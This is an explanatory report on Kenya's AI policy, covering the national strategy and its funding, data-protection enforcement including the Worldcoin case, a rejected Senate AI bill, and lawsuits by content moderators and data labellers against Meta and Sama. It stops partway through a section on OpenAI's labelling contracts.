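# Kenya and AI: national strategy, content-moderation lawsuits and safety diplomacy

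## From the 2018 taskforce to the national AI strategy

Since 2018, Kenya has tried to shape how artificial intelligence is developed and used within its borders. Successive governments have commissioned studies and written a national strategy. Parliament passed a data-protection law in 2019, and legislators have since proposed bills on AI. Kenyan judges have heard claims from workers who reviewed social-media posts and labelled training data for American technology companies. Kenya has also joined an international network of government institutes that test advanced AI. The country trains few large AI systems of its own. It attracts outside interest mostly because foreign developers rely on Kenyan workers for some of the least visible labour in AI, and because it is among the few African states taking part in talks on AI safety.

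### Who makes technology policy

The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (the ICT ministry) writes national technology policy. It is headed by a cabinet secretary, Kenya's title for a minister, and William Kabogo has held the post since early 2025. Parliament, made up of the National Assembly and a Senate that represents the country's 47 counties, makes the law. Regulators apply it in their own fields, with the Data Commissioner covering personal data, the Central Bank finance, and the Kenya Bureau of Standards technical standards. Courts can strike down a statute or stop a government programme that breaches the 2010 constitution. No single body is in charge of AI. The ministry conceded in the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) that several bodies were working on the subject independently, without a unified approach.

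A strategy sets out goals and projects to reach them, but it creates no duties that a court would enforce against a company. A policy states the position the government will follow in its own decisions, and often serves as the basis for a bill. An act of Parliament binds both companies and officials. The ministry planned to begin with an AI strategy, follow it with a national policy and light regulation, and introduce an AI act only as the technology matured in Kenya. But by August 2026, a senator's AI bill and the ministry's own draft policy on emerging technologies were moving forward at the same time, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026).

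Nairobi's place in the AI industry began with business process outsourcing (BPO), in which companies contract tasks out to other firms. English is an official language, undersea fibre-optic cables reached the Kenyan coast in 2009, and a young population needed jobs. Nairobi therefore already had the offices and staff when technology companies wanted people for content moderation (reviewing posts and removing those that break a platform's rules or the law) and data labelling (tagging text, images or video by hand to train AI systems). The Government of Kenya counts this workforce among the country's strengths and mentions Sama, an outsourcing company whose disputes with its workers later reached the courts. But people interviewed for the strategy said that many Kenyans who work in AI stay stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation.

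### The taskforce and its report

In early 2018 Joseph Mucheru, then the ICT cabinet secretary, appointed the Distributed Ledgers and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce to work out what each technology could do for Kenya's economy. Bitange Ndemo, an academic and formerly the ministry's most senior civil servant, chaired it. A distributed ledger is a database shared across many computers so that no single holder can alter it unnoticed; blockchain is the best-known kind. Both technologies were fashionable in 2018, though the pairing now looks odd.

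The taskforce reported in 2019. *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, a paper by CIPIT, the technology-law research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes the report as the first of the documents behind the later strategy. The taskforce tied its proposals to the "Big Four" agenda, President Uhuru Kenyatta's programme for manufacturing, food security, housing and health care. Its members thought the difficulty in regulation was balance, because the state should support innovation and competition while protecting consumers, market integrity, financial stability and human life. They recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed, and digital identities to speed up public services.

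Little specific to AI followed at first. The National Digital Master Plan for 2022–2032 repeated the call for an AI strategy and listed what it should cover, from safety and standards to access to datasets. By CIPIT's account, drafting began in April 2024, nearly five years after the taskforce reported. The state broadcaster, KBC, reported in *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan* that the strategy took more than two years to develop, but CIPIT's account is more reliable because its researchers took part in the drafting. In 2025 the Government of Kenya wrote that the country still had no law or regulation specific to AI, and it again proposed regulatory sandboxes, as a project for the next five years.

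### How the ministry wrote the strategy

The German development ministry and the European Union funded much of the work through GIZ, Germany's development agency. The Kenyan ministry also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign office for their support. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international non-profit network, ran the project and led the consultations.

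The drafters began with a review of other countries' strategies and three large workshops. Workshop participants voted for a smaller working group, which met four times in person and twice online. Its members included people from the ministry, the mobile operator Safaricom, the bankers' association, Microsoft, law firms, AI start-ups and the Ministry of Defence. The group also drew on interviews, focus groups, town halls and an online survey. The survey's respondents came from 17 of the 47 counties, mostly from academia, civil society and business, so it is a poor guide to what Kenyans in general think. On the main legal question, one group of respondents wanted AI to develop before the state regulated it, while another wanted clear rules from the outset. Participants in two closing workshops largely endorsed the draft.

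Kabogo launched the national AI strategy in Nairobi on 27 March 2025 before more than 500 guests, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. Kenya became the sixteenth African country to have one. The published text shows signs of haste. Its passage on skills shortages still contains a drafter's bracketed instruction to expand the definition to people outside the technology professions.

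The vision is for Kenya to lead its region in AI research, innovation and commercialisation, and to become a net exporter of AI products. The plan has three pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and four enablers (governance, talent, investment, and ethics, equity and inclusion). Each has one goal, several objectives, flagship projects and indicators.

| Theme | Example of a flagship project | Indicator beside it |
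|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | A national plant making AI chips within five years | Number of semiconductors manufactured |
| Data | Local data labs with clean datasets for researchers | Number of such labs |
| Research and innovation | AI research centres of excellence in different regions | Number of journal papers by local authors |
| Talent | AI awareness and basic skills in school curricula | Number of schools teaching them |
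| Governance | A national policy on AI and emerging technologies | Number of policies implemented |
| Investment | A national innovation fund for AI | Share of the National Research Fund going to AI |
| Ethics, equity and inclusion | Compulsory ethical impact assessments for public-sector AI | Fall in reported incidents of harmful AI |

Only two of the indicators have numerical targets: two public-private projects in five years and a 100 per cent pass rate in cybersecurity audits. The others name a quantity to measure but give no target figure. The last indicator in the table, the number of reported incidents, may even worsen if one of the projects it is supposed to track succeeds. That project is a new channel for citizens to complain about AI, which would presumably increase reports, at least at first.

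### From a goal to an indicator: the three data centres

The infrastructure pillar shows how the scheme works. Its goal is to modernise the national digital infrastructure so that Kenyans can use and develop AI. Under that goal, objective 1.2 is to improve the country's high-performance computing clusters, groups of machines that work together on heavy calculations such as training a model. Its one flagship project is to build three "AI-capable" data centres within five years that meet TIA-942, an American data-centre standard. The drafters expected this to increase both computing power and the capacity to train models in Kenya. They planned to measure progress by the number of local data centres that meet the standard and the share of public-sector computing capacity that joins the national cluster.

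This is among the most concrete commitments in the strategy, but it leaves a lot open. TIA-942 covers things such as power supply, cooling and cabling, so a centre could meet the standard without any AI processors. The strategy lists "GPUs", the chips that do most AI computation, in brackets beside the indicator but gives no quantity. It also gives no starting figure, although Kenya already had several private data centres, and does not specify whether a foreign-owned centre would count towards the three.

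A reader also cannot tell who is responsible for the project. The tables have columns for objectives, projects, outcomes and indicators, but none for a responsible body, a cost or a yearly milestone. Elsewhere the drafters divide the work only by sector, with government providing policy, companies driving innovation, universities doing research and civil society monitoring fairness. The entry *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) in the OECD's database of national AI policies lists the ICT ministry as responsible for the whole strategy. Kenya's national contact point, which submitted the entry in April 2026, answered "yes" when asked whether a monitoring mechanism exists. That answer refers to the indicators and to a monitoring framework that the strategy's drafters had listed as a future milestone. No evaluation had taken place by then, though the ministry expected one.

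On 30 June 2026, fifteen months after the strategy's launch, Capital FM's *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy* (2026) reported a new committee to coordinate AI policy across government.

### The money

At the launch, Kabogo put the strategy's cost at 152 billion Kenyan shillings, about $1.18 billion, over five years. That averages about 30 billion shillings a year. The figure was an estimate of what the plan would need, though Kimani (2025) reported it as a budget in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*. The published strategy includes neither the total nor a breakdown by project, so outsiders cannot check how the ministry calculated it.

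In August 2026 Capital FM found no allocation specifically for the strategy in the 2026/27 national budget. Kihaki, in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*, also reported that the government had no dedicated budget for AI and linked the gap to worries about the 2027 general election. The state may still be spending money on the strategy's aims, because ministries can pay for broadband, school curricula or a government data centre under other headings. But the missing budget line does mean that Parliament has not voted a sum for the plan itself, and that nobody can compare what the state spends with the 152 billion shillings it said it needed.

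The drafters had expected money from elsewhere too. They proposed an innovation fund drawn from the National Research Fund, public-private partnerships, special economic zones for AI companies, and incentives for pension funds to invest. They also warned that Kenyan AI already relied heavily on international organisations and private companies, which could reduce its independence. The offers made since then are of that kind. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* cites the United Arab Emirates' $1 billion initiative for AI projects in African countries, announced in November 2025. In September 2026, Capital FM's *Italy commits Sh10 billion to AI infrastructure in Africa* reported an Italian programme in which Kenya would play a leading role. Both are for the continent, and the Italian sum would cover less than 7 per cent of Kenya's estimate even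 if all of it went to Kenya.

Michael Michie, a Kenyan technology executive who sat on the strategy's working group, told The Standard that foreign money would help most if it paid for computing power, which start-ups and researchers struggle to afford. He wanted the government to make such funding conditional on local capability, local control where needed, and benefits that spread to local businesses.

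### Reception

Reviewers have mostly liked the strategy's ambition. CIPIT praises its attention to local languages and data, its choice of priority uses in health, education, agriculture and public services, and its fit with the African Union's 2024 continental strategy. But CIPIT is not an independent reviewer, because one of its staff was the project's legal expert, another sat on the working group, and the drafters took their method for classifying stakeholders from a paper by CIPIT researchers.

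*A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (Muchiri, 2025), from the University of Cape Town, is more critical. Muchiri credits the ministry with a bold vision and a consultation that met constitutional standards, but objects to how the strategy treats indigenous communities. She argues that it presents them as generators of data, validators of systems and passive consumers, although they create and look after knowledge that AI products need. For example, a health chatbot is no use to people whose language it cannot handle until speakers of that language adapt it. She also objects that the strategy describes ownership in terms of intellectual property, which assigns exclusive rights to a particular holder, while many communities govern shared knowledge through customary law. She cites a case in which exclusive rights over a compilation of African languages restricted later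 linguistic research.

The drafters have a partial reply. "Participation and co-creation" is one of their eight guiding principles, and people in their focus groups asked for indigenous knowledge and local languages in AI systems. But Muchiri seems right on this point, because the principle is less evident in the strategy's projects than in its values. The planned data labs are for researchers and model developers, and none of the flagship projects gives a community a say over data about its language or customs. In their stakeholder map, the drafters class citizens as "customers" with high interest and low influence, and recommend involving them periodically.

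Neither review covers cost or who will carry out the projects. Judging by the evidence since the launch, those were the weaker parts of the plan.

### The data centre at Olkaria

The largest test of the strategy's infrastructure pillar was under way before the strategy came out. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya. The main project was a data centre at Olkaria in the Rift Valley that would run on geothermal power, which Kenya has in unusual abundance. The partners planned to start with 100 megawatts and spoke of expanding to one gigawatt. The site would host a new East Africa region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to TechCabal's *Microsoft begins search for new Kenya country manager as Phyllis Migwi exits*. The Kenyan government cited the deal in the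 strategy as proof that it had mobilised finance for AI.

Two years later the project had stalled. *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (Bloomberg, 2026), published on 11 May, cited people familiar with the talks who said the two companies wanted the state to promise to buy a set amount of the centre's capacity each year. The government could not give guarantees at the level Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down. The same people said the partners might scale the project back. In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it the company's most stalled African project and noted that the new regional head came from government relations. No published decision has cancelled the centre or settled its size.

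Bloomberg's account rests on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, the dispute exposes a weakness in the strategy's economics. The strategy had argued that government could "anchor demand" for AI by buying first, and that private investment would follow. A long-term contract for computing capacity would have anchored demand in this way, but the state could not sign one on the terms offered. It may have been right to refuse, since such a contract would have bound the treasury to pay for capacity whether or not ministries used it. The plan for three data centres by 2030 still lost its most prominent source of capital, at least for now.

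### Researchers, engineers and Microsoft's withdrawal

Kenya's AI research community is older than the strategy. IBM opened a research laboratory in Nairobi in 2013. The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African machine-learning researchers, met at Kenyatta University in 2019. Masakhane, a pan-African grassroots organisation whose members build technology for African languages, is one of the initiatives the strategy highlights. Strathmore and the Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology teach specialised AI courses. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, gave Kenya 48.8 per cent for innovation capacity in its 2023 index of government readiness for AI, compared with 32.93 per cent for sub-Saharan Africa as a whole.

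The Government of Kenya considered the country's research disjointed and underfunded, and feared that its best specialists would leave for better pay abroad. Global companies' laboratories and engineering centres were part of its response. They kept skilled people in Nairobi, but head offices overseas would decide whether those sites stayed.

Microsoft's Africa Development Centre was among the largest of these employers. The company announced it in May 2019, with sites in Nairobi and Lagos, and planned to spend $100 million over five years. By March 2022 the Nairobi site had more than 450 full-time staff, according to Microsoft (2022), and by that December it had more than 500 engineers. The company closed the Lagos site in 2024, as Citizen Digital's *Microsoft to shut Africa development centre in Nigeria* reported.

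On 12 October 2026 staff at Microsoft's development centre in Nairobi learned that it was closing too. *Microsoft Shuts Down Africa Development Centre in Nairobi* (Techweez, 2026) reports that employees told CIO Africa that management had told everyone at the centre their jobs were being cut. Microsoft's spokesperson described "proposed changes" that had affected the engineering department, without using the word "closure" or denying one. The next day Capital FM, in a story republished by allAfrica as *Kenya* (2026), wrote that only part of the centre would close, while Wakoba (2026), in *Microsoft's Nairobi Engineering Hub Closes, Puts 400 Jobs at Risk*, reported that about 400 engineering jobs were at risk. Microsoft has not given a figure or a date, and says it will keep other employees in Kenya.

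Kabogo met a Microsoft delegation on the day the news broke. He said he had urged the company to protect jobs at the centre, and that the two sides would draft a joint action plan on AI in government, digital public services, cybersecurity, infrastructure and skills. Techweez could not establish whether the closure had prompted the meeting, and Kabogo gave no job numbers in his statement.

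## Data protection enforcement and the attempts to pass an AI law

The Data Protection Act of 2019, unlike the national strategy, is binding, and it is still the main statute Kenyans can use when an AI system handles their personal data or makes decisions about them. Parliament modelled it on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It has no chapter on AI and applies to the technology only through its general rules on personal data.

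### What the Data Protection Act requires

An organisation needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as consent, a contract, a legal duty or its own legitimate interests. Consent is valid only if the person gave it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information, and the organisation must be able to prove this. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, which includes biometrics, health, ethnic origin, property details and the names of a person's children.

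An organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment before starting any project that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment sets out what the organisation will do with the data, why it needs to, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. If the risk still looks high, the organisation must consult the Data Commissioner before starting.

Section 35 comes closest to regulating AI itself. It gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them significantly. If a lending app rejects a borrower because of a score that software computed from her phone records, the lender must notify her in writing, and she can ask it to reconsider or to decide again with a person involved. But the right has wide exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law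 or made with the person's consent. The word "solely" narrows the right further, because a decision may fall outside the section if a loan officer approves whatever the software recommends.

The Data Commissioner registers organisations that handle personal data, investigates complaints and issues enforcement notices. Ignoring a notice is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. She can also fine an organisation up to five million shillings (about $39,000) or, for a company, 1 per cent of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower, so even a multinational cannot be fined more than five million. In September 2023 her office fined a digital lender, a Nairobi nightspot and a school a total of a little over nine million shillings. The nightspot and the school had posted people's pictures without proper consent.

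Immaculate Kassait, the first data commissioner, set up the office and left in November 2026 after six years. In a Capital FM interview on allAfrica, she recalled that some institutions answered the office's first letters by asking "Who are you?" Some data handlers were still not meeting basic requirements in August 2026, when the office gave them 14 days to renew expired registration certificates. President Ruto's nominee to succeed Kassait, Lydia Chelagat, faced vetting by the National Assembly, as Ngugi (2026) reported in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya's Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*.

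Chelagat would inherit a dispute over whether the office can award damages to victims. The High Court set aside an order for a clinic called Nutrihealth to pay 1.25 million shillings over its CCTV cameras, because the clinic had not had a hearing. The judge added that the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages (Rijo, 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The complaint goes back to the office in January 2027. If other judges take the same view, a person harmed by an automated decision might win a finding from the regulator and still have to sue for money.

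### Worldcoin

The largest test of the Act so far involved Worldcoin, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded and the company Tools for Humanity develops. It aims to give every person digital proof that they are not a bot. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software turns the image into a numerical code that differs from person to person. In return, new members got tokens of the project's cryptocurrency, worth about 7,000 shillings at the public launch in July 2023. Long queues formed in Nairobi, and more than 350,000 Kenyans signed up.

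| Body | Date | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Commissioner | May 2023 | Told Tools for Humanity to stop collecting iris and face data | Collection continued |
| Interior ministry | 2 August 2023 | Suspended Worldcoin's activities across the country | Scanning stopped |
| Data Commissioner, through the High Court | August 2023 | Obtained an interim order to preserve the data | Kept the evidence in place |
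| National Assembly inquiry | August–September 2023 | Recommended disabling Worldcoin's platforms and investigating the company | Not binding |
| Police | June 2024 | Closed their investigation | No charges |
| High Court | 5 May 2025 | Ordered deletion within seven days | Binding on the company |

The Data Commissioner was the first to act, but the company behind Worldcoin carried on after she told it to stop. Her office had earlier registered the company as a data handler, which is a formality and not an approval. The interior ministry has no special role in data protection, yet its order ended the scanning nine days after the launch. The members of Parliament who held the inquiry also wanted a law on virtual assets, because no single regulator covered Worldcoin. Financial authorities were responsible for its tokens and the Data Commissioner for its scans.

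Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates constitutional cases, brought the High Court case with other applicants. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled against the company, mainly because it had collected biometric data without an adequate impact assessment and had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent, which made their consent invalid. She barred the company from collecting more biometric data until it met the Act's requirements.

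The ruling on consent could matter well beyond Worldcoin, because AI developers often pay people for recordings of their voices or pictures of their faces to train their systems. The judgment does not forbid this, but a company that pays Kenyans for biometric data now has to show that they would have consented without the money, which is hard to do when they are poor.

Her order came 21 months after the suspension and required the Data Commissioner to supervise the deletion. Compliance is hard for anyone but the company to verify, because it had turned images into codes and held data outside Kenya. Any confirmation from the Commissioner would depend largely on what the company was willing to show her staff.

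### A licence to write AI

The first proposal for an AI statute came from the Robotics Society of Kenya, which drafted a Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill in late 2023 and took it to the National Assembly's committee on communications. The bill would have created a statutory professional body, much like those for lawyers and engineers, to register and license people who work in robotics and AI. Practising without a licence would have been an offence.

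Developers immediately disliked the licensing proposal. Many Kenyan programmers taught themselves, and they saw a licence as a barrier to work that anyone with a laptop can do. They also objected that the drafters seemed to be proposing that a body much like the drafters' own association control entry to the trade. Licensing suits professions with an established body of knowledge to test, which AI lacked in 2023. A licence would also have been a poor guide to the risk of a particular product, since a qualified engineer can build a discriminatory credit score as easily as an amateur can. The proposal did not get past the committee.

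### Generative AI in the 2024 protests

In June 2024 young Kenyans, who called themselves Gen Z, protested against the Finance Bill, a package of tax rises that at first included VAT on bread. The bill was long and technical. Kelvin Onkundi, a software engineer, built Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology that answered questions about how the clauses would affect prices. Another chatbot, Corrupt Politicians GPT, listed scandals linked to named politicians. On 25 June protesters broke into Parliament, and the next day Ruto declined to sign the bill.

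Some protesters also used AI tools to make images mocking Ruto and his allies, and by the end of 2024 pictures of politicians in coffins were circulating on X. That December, unidentified men abducted several young government critics, including Billy Mwangi, a student who had shared a doctored picture of Ruto in a coffin. Most came home in early January. The police denied involvement.

Deception came from more than one side. Fact-checkers found that people had passed off old videos and synthetic pictures as scenes from the protests. In November 2025 Amnesty International described a network of paid X users who drowned out protest hashtags with pro-government ones, and reported that women activists had been targeted with AI-generated pornographic images. In February 2025 the foreign ministry's most senior civil servant carelessly shared a fake CNN video praising Kenya.

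None of this shows that AI decided the outcome of the protests. The chatbots probably made a difficult bill easier to discuss, but people needed little help to understand taxes on everyday goods. The episode left politicians with a lasting worry about synthetic media, and with a general election due in 2027, they turned to criminal law to address it.

### Cybercrime law and AI content

The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 has no provisions specific to AI. Police and prosecutors could treat a fabricated video like any other false publication, under sections 22 and 23. In October 2025 Ruto signed amendments to the act that allowed the government's National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee to order internet providers to block websites and apps that carried unlawful content, including terrorist material and child sexual abuse.

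Raymond Omollo, the senior civil servant for internal security, made the government's case in mid-2026. He said that attacks on public institutions were rising and causing losses of billions of shillings a year, and that people were using AI-made content to manipulate opinion before the election (Ngugi, 2026, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*). Both dangers are real. A convincing fake of a candidate or an election official can spread widely in the hours before a vote, while a trial takes months.

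Critics objected that officials would decide what Kenyans could read and that people would censor themselves. The courts largely agreed. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal struck down sections 22 and 23 because they could punish honest mistakes as well as deliberate deceit (Ngugi, 2026, *How Courts Are Narrowing the CMCA's Reach Against Journalists*). On 2 July Justice Patricia Mande of the High Court struck down the blocking power, which she called "the most severe form of censorship". The state's lawyers had argued that judicial oversight was implied, but Mande rejected this because Parliament had created a separate procedure with court supervision in the same amendments (Gichigi, 2026, *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act*).

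She also struck down an offence of sending communications "likely to cause" someone to take their own life, because nobody could tell in advance what it covered. She upheld the rest of the amendments and rejected the complaint that Parliament had not consulted the public properly. The government can therefore still ask a court to act against harmful content. But it has lost its two general offences of publishing falsehoods, so a political deepfake is now a crime only if it amounts to another offence, such as fraud or harassment.

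### Senator Nyamu's bill

Karen Nyamu, a senator nominated by her party, published her Artificial Intelligence Bill on 19 February 2026. iAfrica reported that the High Court had issued an order two weeks earlier on an urgent petition over the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI. Nyamu argued that Parliament had passed the existing laws before anyone foresaw AI's effects. Capital FM quoted her as saying, "We can't be consumers of AI without regulating it."

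Her bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The president would appoint the commissioner, with Parliament's approval, to a five-year term renewable once. The commissioner could inspect systems, demand records, run regulatory sandboxes and issue enforcement notices, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The commissioner would also sort AI systems into tiers loosely based on the European Union's AI Act.

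| Tier | Description in the bill | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Severe threats | Prohibited, with exceptions by regulation |
| High | Critical sectors such as health, education, farming, finance, security, employment and public administration | Risk and human rights assessments before use, records for five years, annual reports, entry in a public register |
| Limited | Moderate risks | General duties only |
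| Minimal | Negligible risks | General duties only |

The bill would require every provider or deployer, even of a minimal-risk system, to tell users what the system is for, how far it is automated and what has been done about bias. Failure to disclose this could bring a fine of one million shillings or six months in prison. Anyone whose system was likely to affect jobs would also have to assess how many people it might displace and help to retrain them.

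The most serious offences would carry a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. These offences include using a prohibited system, putting a high-risk system into service without an assessment, and distributing AI-generated content that uses someone's image or voice without consent and is likely to cause harm. Directors who knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty.

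Press reports have exaggerated the fines. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, describes penalties of five million shillings "or a percentage of annual turnover" and a separate AI Authority. The clauses reproduced by the law firm Oraro contain neither, but they let the commissioner impose administrative fines at levels the minister would set later by regulation.

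The text needed another draft. The penalty clause cites section 34, which covers public bodies, instead of section 35, which contains the offences. A clause on the AI Commissioner's budget mentions the Data Commissioner, presumably because it was copied from the 2019 Act. More seriously, the president could remove the supposedly independent commissioner on the ICT minister's recommendation, on grounds including incompetence. The minister would also write the detailed criteria for the risk tiers, so companies could not tell from the act which rules applied to them.

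### For and against the bill

The best argument for the bill concerns decisions that people cannot see. Monyango's opinion piece *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* argues that institutions must stay accountable when algorithms influence hiring, lending and insurance. The Data Protection Act helps a borrower only after she is rejected, and only if she knows that software made the decision. Under the bill, a lender would have to check the system for harm before using it, and a public register would list the system.

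Other writers worried about who would bear the burden. Nyongesa (2026) wrote in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* that a student who uses AI to launch a small project could get caught in rules designed for billion-dollar companies. This is partly wrong because the bill excludes people who use AI privately. But a student who released an app would count as a provider, and an app that advised farmers could fall into the high-risk tier. Kenya's start-ups work mostly in farming, health, lending and education, all of which the bill treats as high-risk.

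Law firms disagreed about the merits. Bowmans saw a danger of overreach and legal uncertainty. Oraro called the penalties proportionate, but warned that the new office would overlap with the Data Commissioner and the cybercrime agencies. General law already covers some AI failures. For example, a bank whose AI misses suspicious transactions may be liable under anti-money-laundering rules, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026).

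The offence on likenesses was the weakest part constitutionally. It covers content that "causes or is likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation", with no exception for satire or journalism unless the minister adds one by regulation. It would apply to many of the images protesters made of Ruto. After the rulings of March and July 2026, an offence based on likely effects and misinformation would probably not have survived a challenge. An offence limited to sexual images and deliberate impersonation would have had a better chance and covered much of the worst abuse.

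### The committee's rejection and the ministry's policy

The Senate gave the bill its first reading on 2 April 2026 and sent it to its committee on information, communication and technology. The committee's report was due on 2 May, three days before public comment closed on 5 May, according to Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*. The committee took until October to report.

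The committee rejected the bill because its members thought the penalties too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young industry. They said the combination of fines, criminal liability and continuing duties would push local developers out of the market. Their complaint about compliance is stronger than the one about penalties, because the bill's maximum of five million shillings and two years in prison is the same as the maximum for defying the Data Commissioner, which Kenyan start-ups already face. But since the cap is the same for every company, a maximum fine could ruin a start-up and would hardly affect a large foreign developer. The committee could have asked for lighter duties on small firms, or fines in proportion to turnover, instead of rejecting the whole bill.

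On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill and to wait for a national policy before legislating. The full Senate has yet to decide. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a tracker entry by the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo, lists the bill at its second reading, with no recorded vote.

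The ICT ministry published its draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy for comment in 2026. The draft covers more technologies than Nyamu's bill and builds on existing laws, including the Data Protection Act. It calls for greater transparency towards the public, but because it is a policy and not a law, it would give a rejected borrower no new right to sue. Nyamu's bill did name a regulator for AI, which still has no dedicated regulator in Kenya.

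Agreeing on the policy before passing a law could prevent a second regulator from duplicating the Data Commissioner's work, and it follows the order the ministry set out in its strategy. But the committee gave no known deadline, and the election will soon take up Parliament's time. Until a law passes, AI in Kenya remains under the 2019 Act, which has low fines and a narrow right on automated decisions.

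Also on 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* that a government technical committee wanted a national framework against AI-enabled attacks and synthetic media. If its members want powers to remove content before the 2027 vote, they will have to involve a judge, because the High Court has already ruled that a committee cannot block content.

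## Lawsuits over content moderation and data labelling

While Parliament debated new rules for AI, workers in Nairobi were suing under existing laws. They rely on the 2010 constitution and two 2007 statutes, the Employment Act and the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Most of them reviewed posts for Facebook, whose owner, Meta, never signed a contract with them.

### The contract chain

Sama, an outsourcing company, began moderating content for Meta in Nairobi in March 2019. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that it came to do most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Sama hired and paid the moderators, while Meta wrote the rules on what to remove. Meta may not have hired Sama directly. Sama told the Employment and Labour Relations Court that one of Meta's contractors had passed the work on to it, and a judge remarked that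 this contractor had not been identified. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, describes a study by a moderators' union and a Swiss non-profit that traced outsourcing chains from 39 African countries, through subcontractors, to clients including Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

Kenyan law makes the employer responsible for fair dismissal and much of workplace safety, so it matters whether Sama alone employed the moderators or Meta did too. If only Sama did, they can recover no more than Sama can pay. If Meta did too, a foreign company cannot avoid those duties by hiring a contractor, and every company that outsources work to Nairobi would have to consider whether it has the same duties.

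| Case | Filed | Claimants | Main complaint | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motaung v Sama and Meta | May 2022 | A former moderator, for himself and colleagues | Deceptive recruitment, poor conditions, union-busting | Waiting for a hearing date (April 2026) |
| Arendse and others v Meta, Sama and Majorel | March 2023 | 43 moderators at first, over 180 later | Sham redundancy and blacklisting | Joined with Motaung's case |
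| Meareg v Meta | December 2022 | Two Ethiopians and Katiba Institute | Spread of hatred during the Tigray war | Dispute over new evidence (November 2026) |
| Thirty former moderators v Meta and Sama | 2026 | 30 | Trauma and exploitation | Undecided |

### The work and its effects

In April 2019 Mahlet Yilma Lemma, then living in Ethiopia, answered an advertisement for Amharic-speaking call-centre agents in Nairobi, with a salary of more than $500. Her offer letter called her a content moderator, a term she did not understand until training, according to her affidavit, which the Employment and Labour Relations Court of Kenya summarised in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). She had to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video and decide whether it broke Meta's rules. She had to review 500 to 1,000 items a day, averaging no more than 60 seconds on each. An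 eight-hour shift without breaks would allow 29 to 58 seconds per item.

Another moderator, who moderated content about the war in northern Ethiopia, said that every day she saw mutilated bodies and people burned alive. She said Sama's "wellness counsellors" had no training as psychologists, and a non-disclosure agreement kept her from talking about the work at home. Moderators told the Associated Press that they earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Sama called the allegations in the first lawsuit "inaccurate and disappointing". Its late founder, Leila Janah, had defended its pay by saying that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

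The moderators filed little medical evidence at first. By mid-2023 they had filed one psychiatrist's report, in which the doctor linked Lemma's insomnia to her changing shifts and recommended day work. It contained little about the effect of violent images. In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed assessments by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He had assessed 144 moderators who volunteered, out of 185 in the litigation. The Guardian reported that he diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, and that most cases were severe even though the moderators had left the job at least a year before.

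The result is striking, but the volunteers had a claim in progress and Kanyanya had no comparison group. Some of the moderators were also war refugees, so Meta and Sama can argue that the trauma had another cause. The diagnoses make it hard to deny that many of the moderators are ill, but proving why will take cross-examination and probably their earlier medical records.

### Labelling for OpenAI

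In late 2021 OpenAI signed three data-labelling contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Workers read passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence and tagged them by type. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to keep such text out of ChatGPT.

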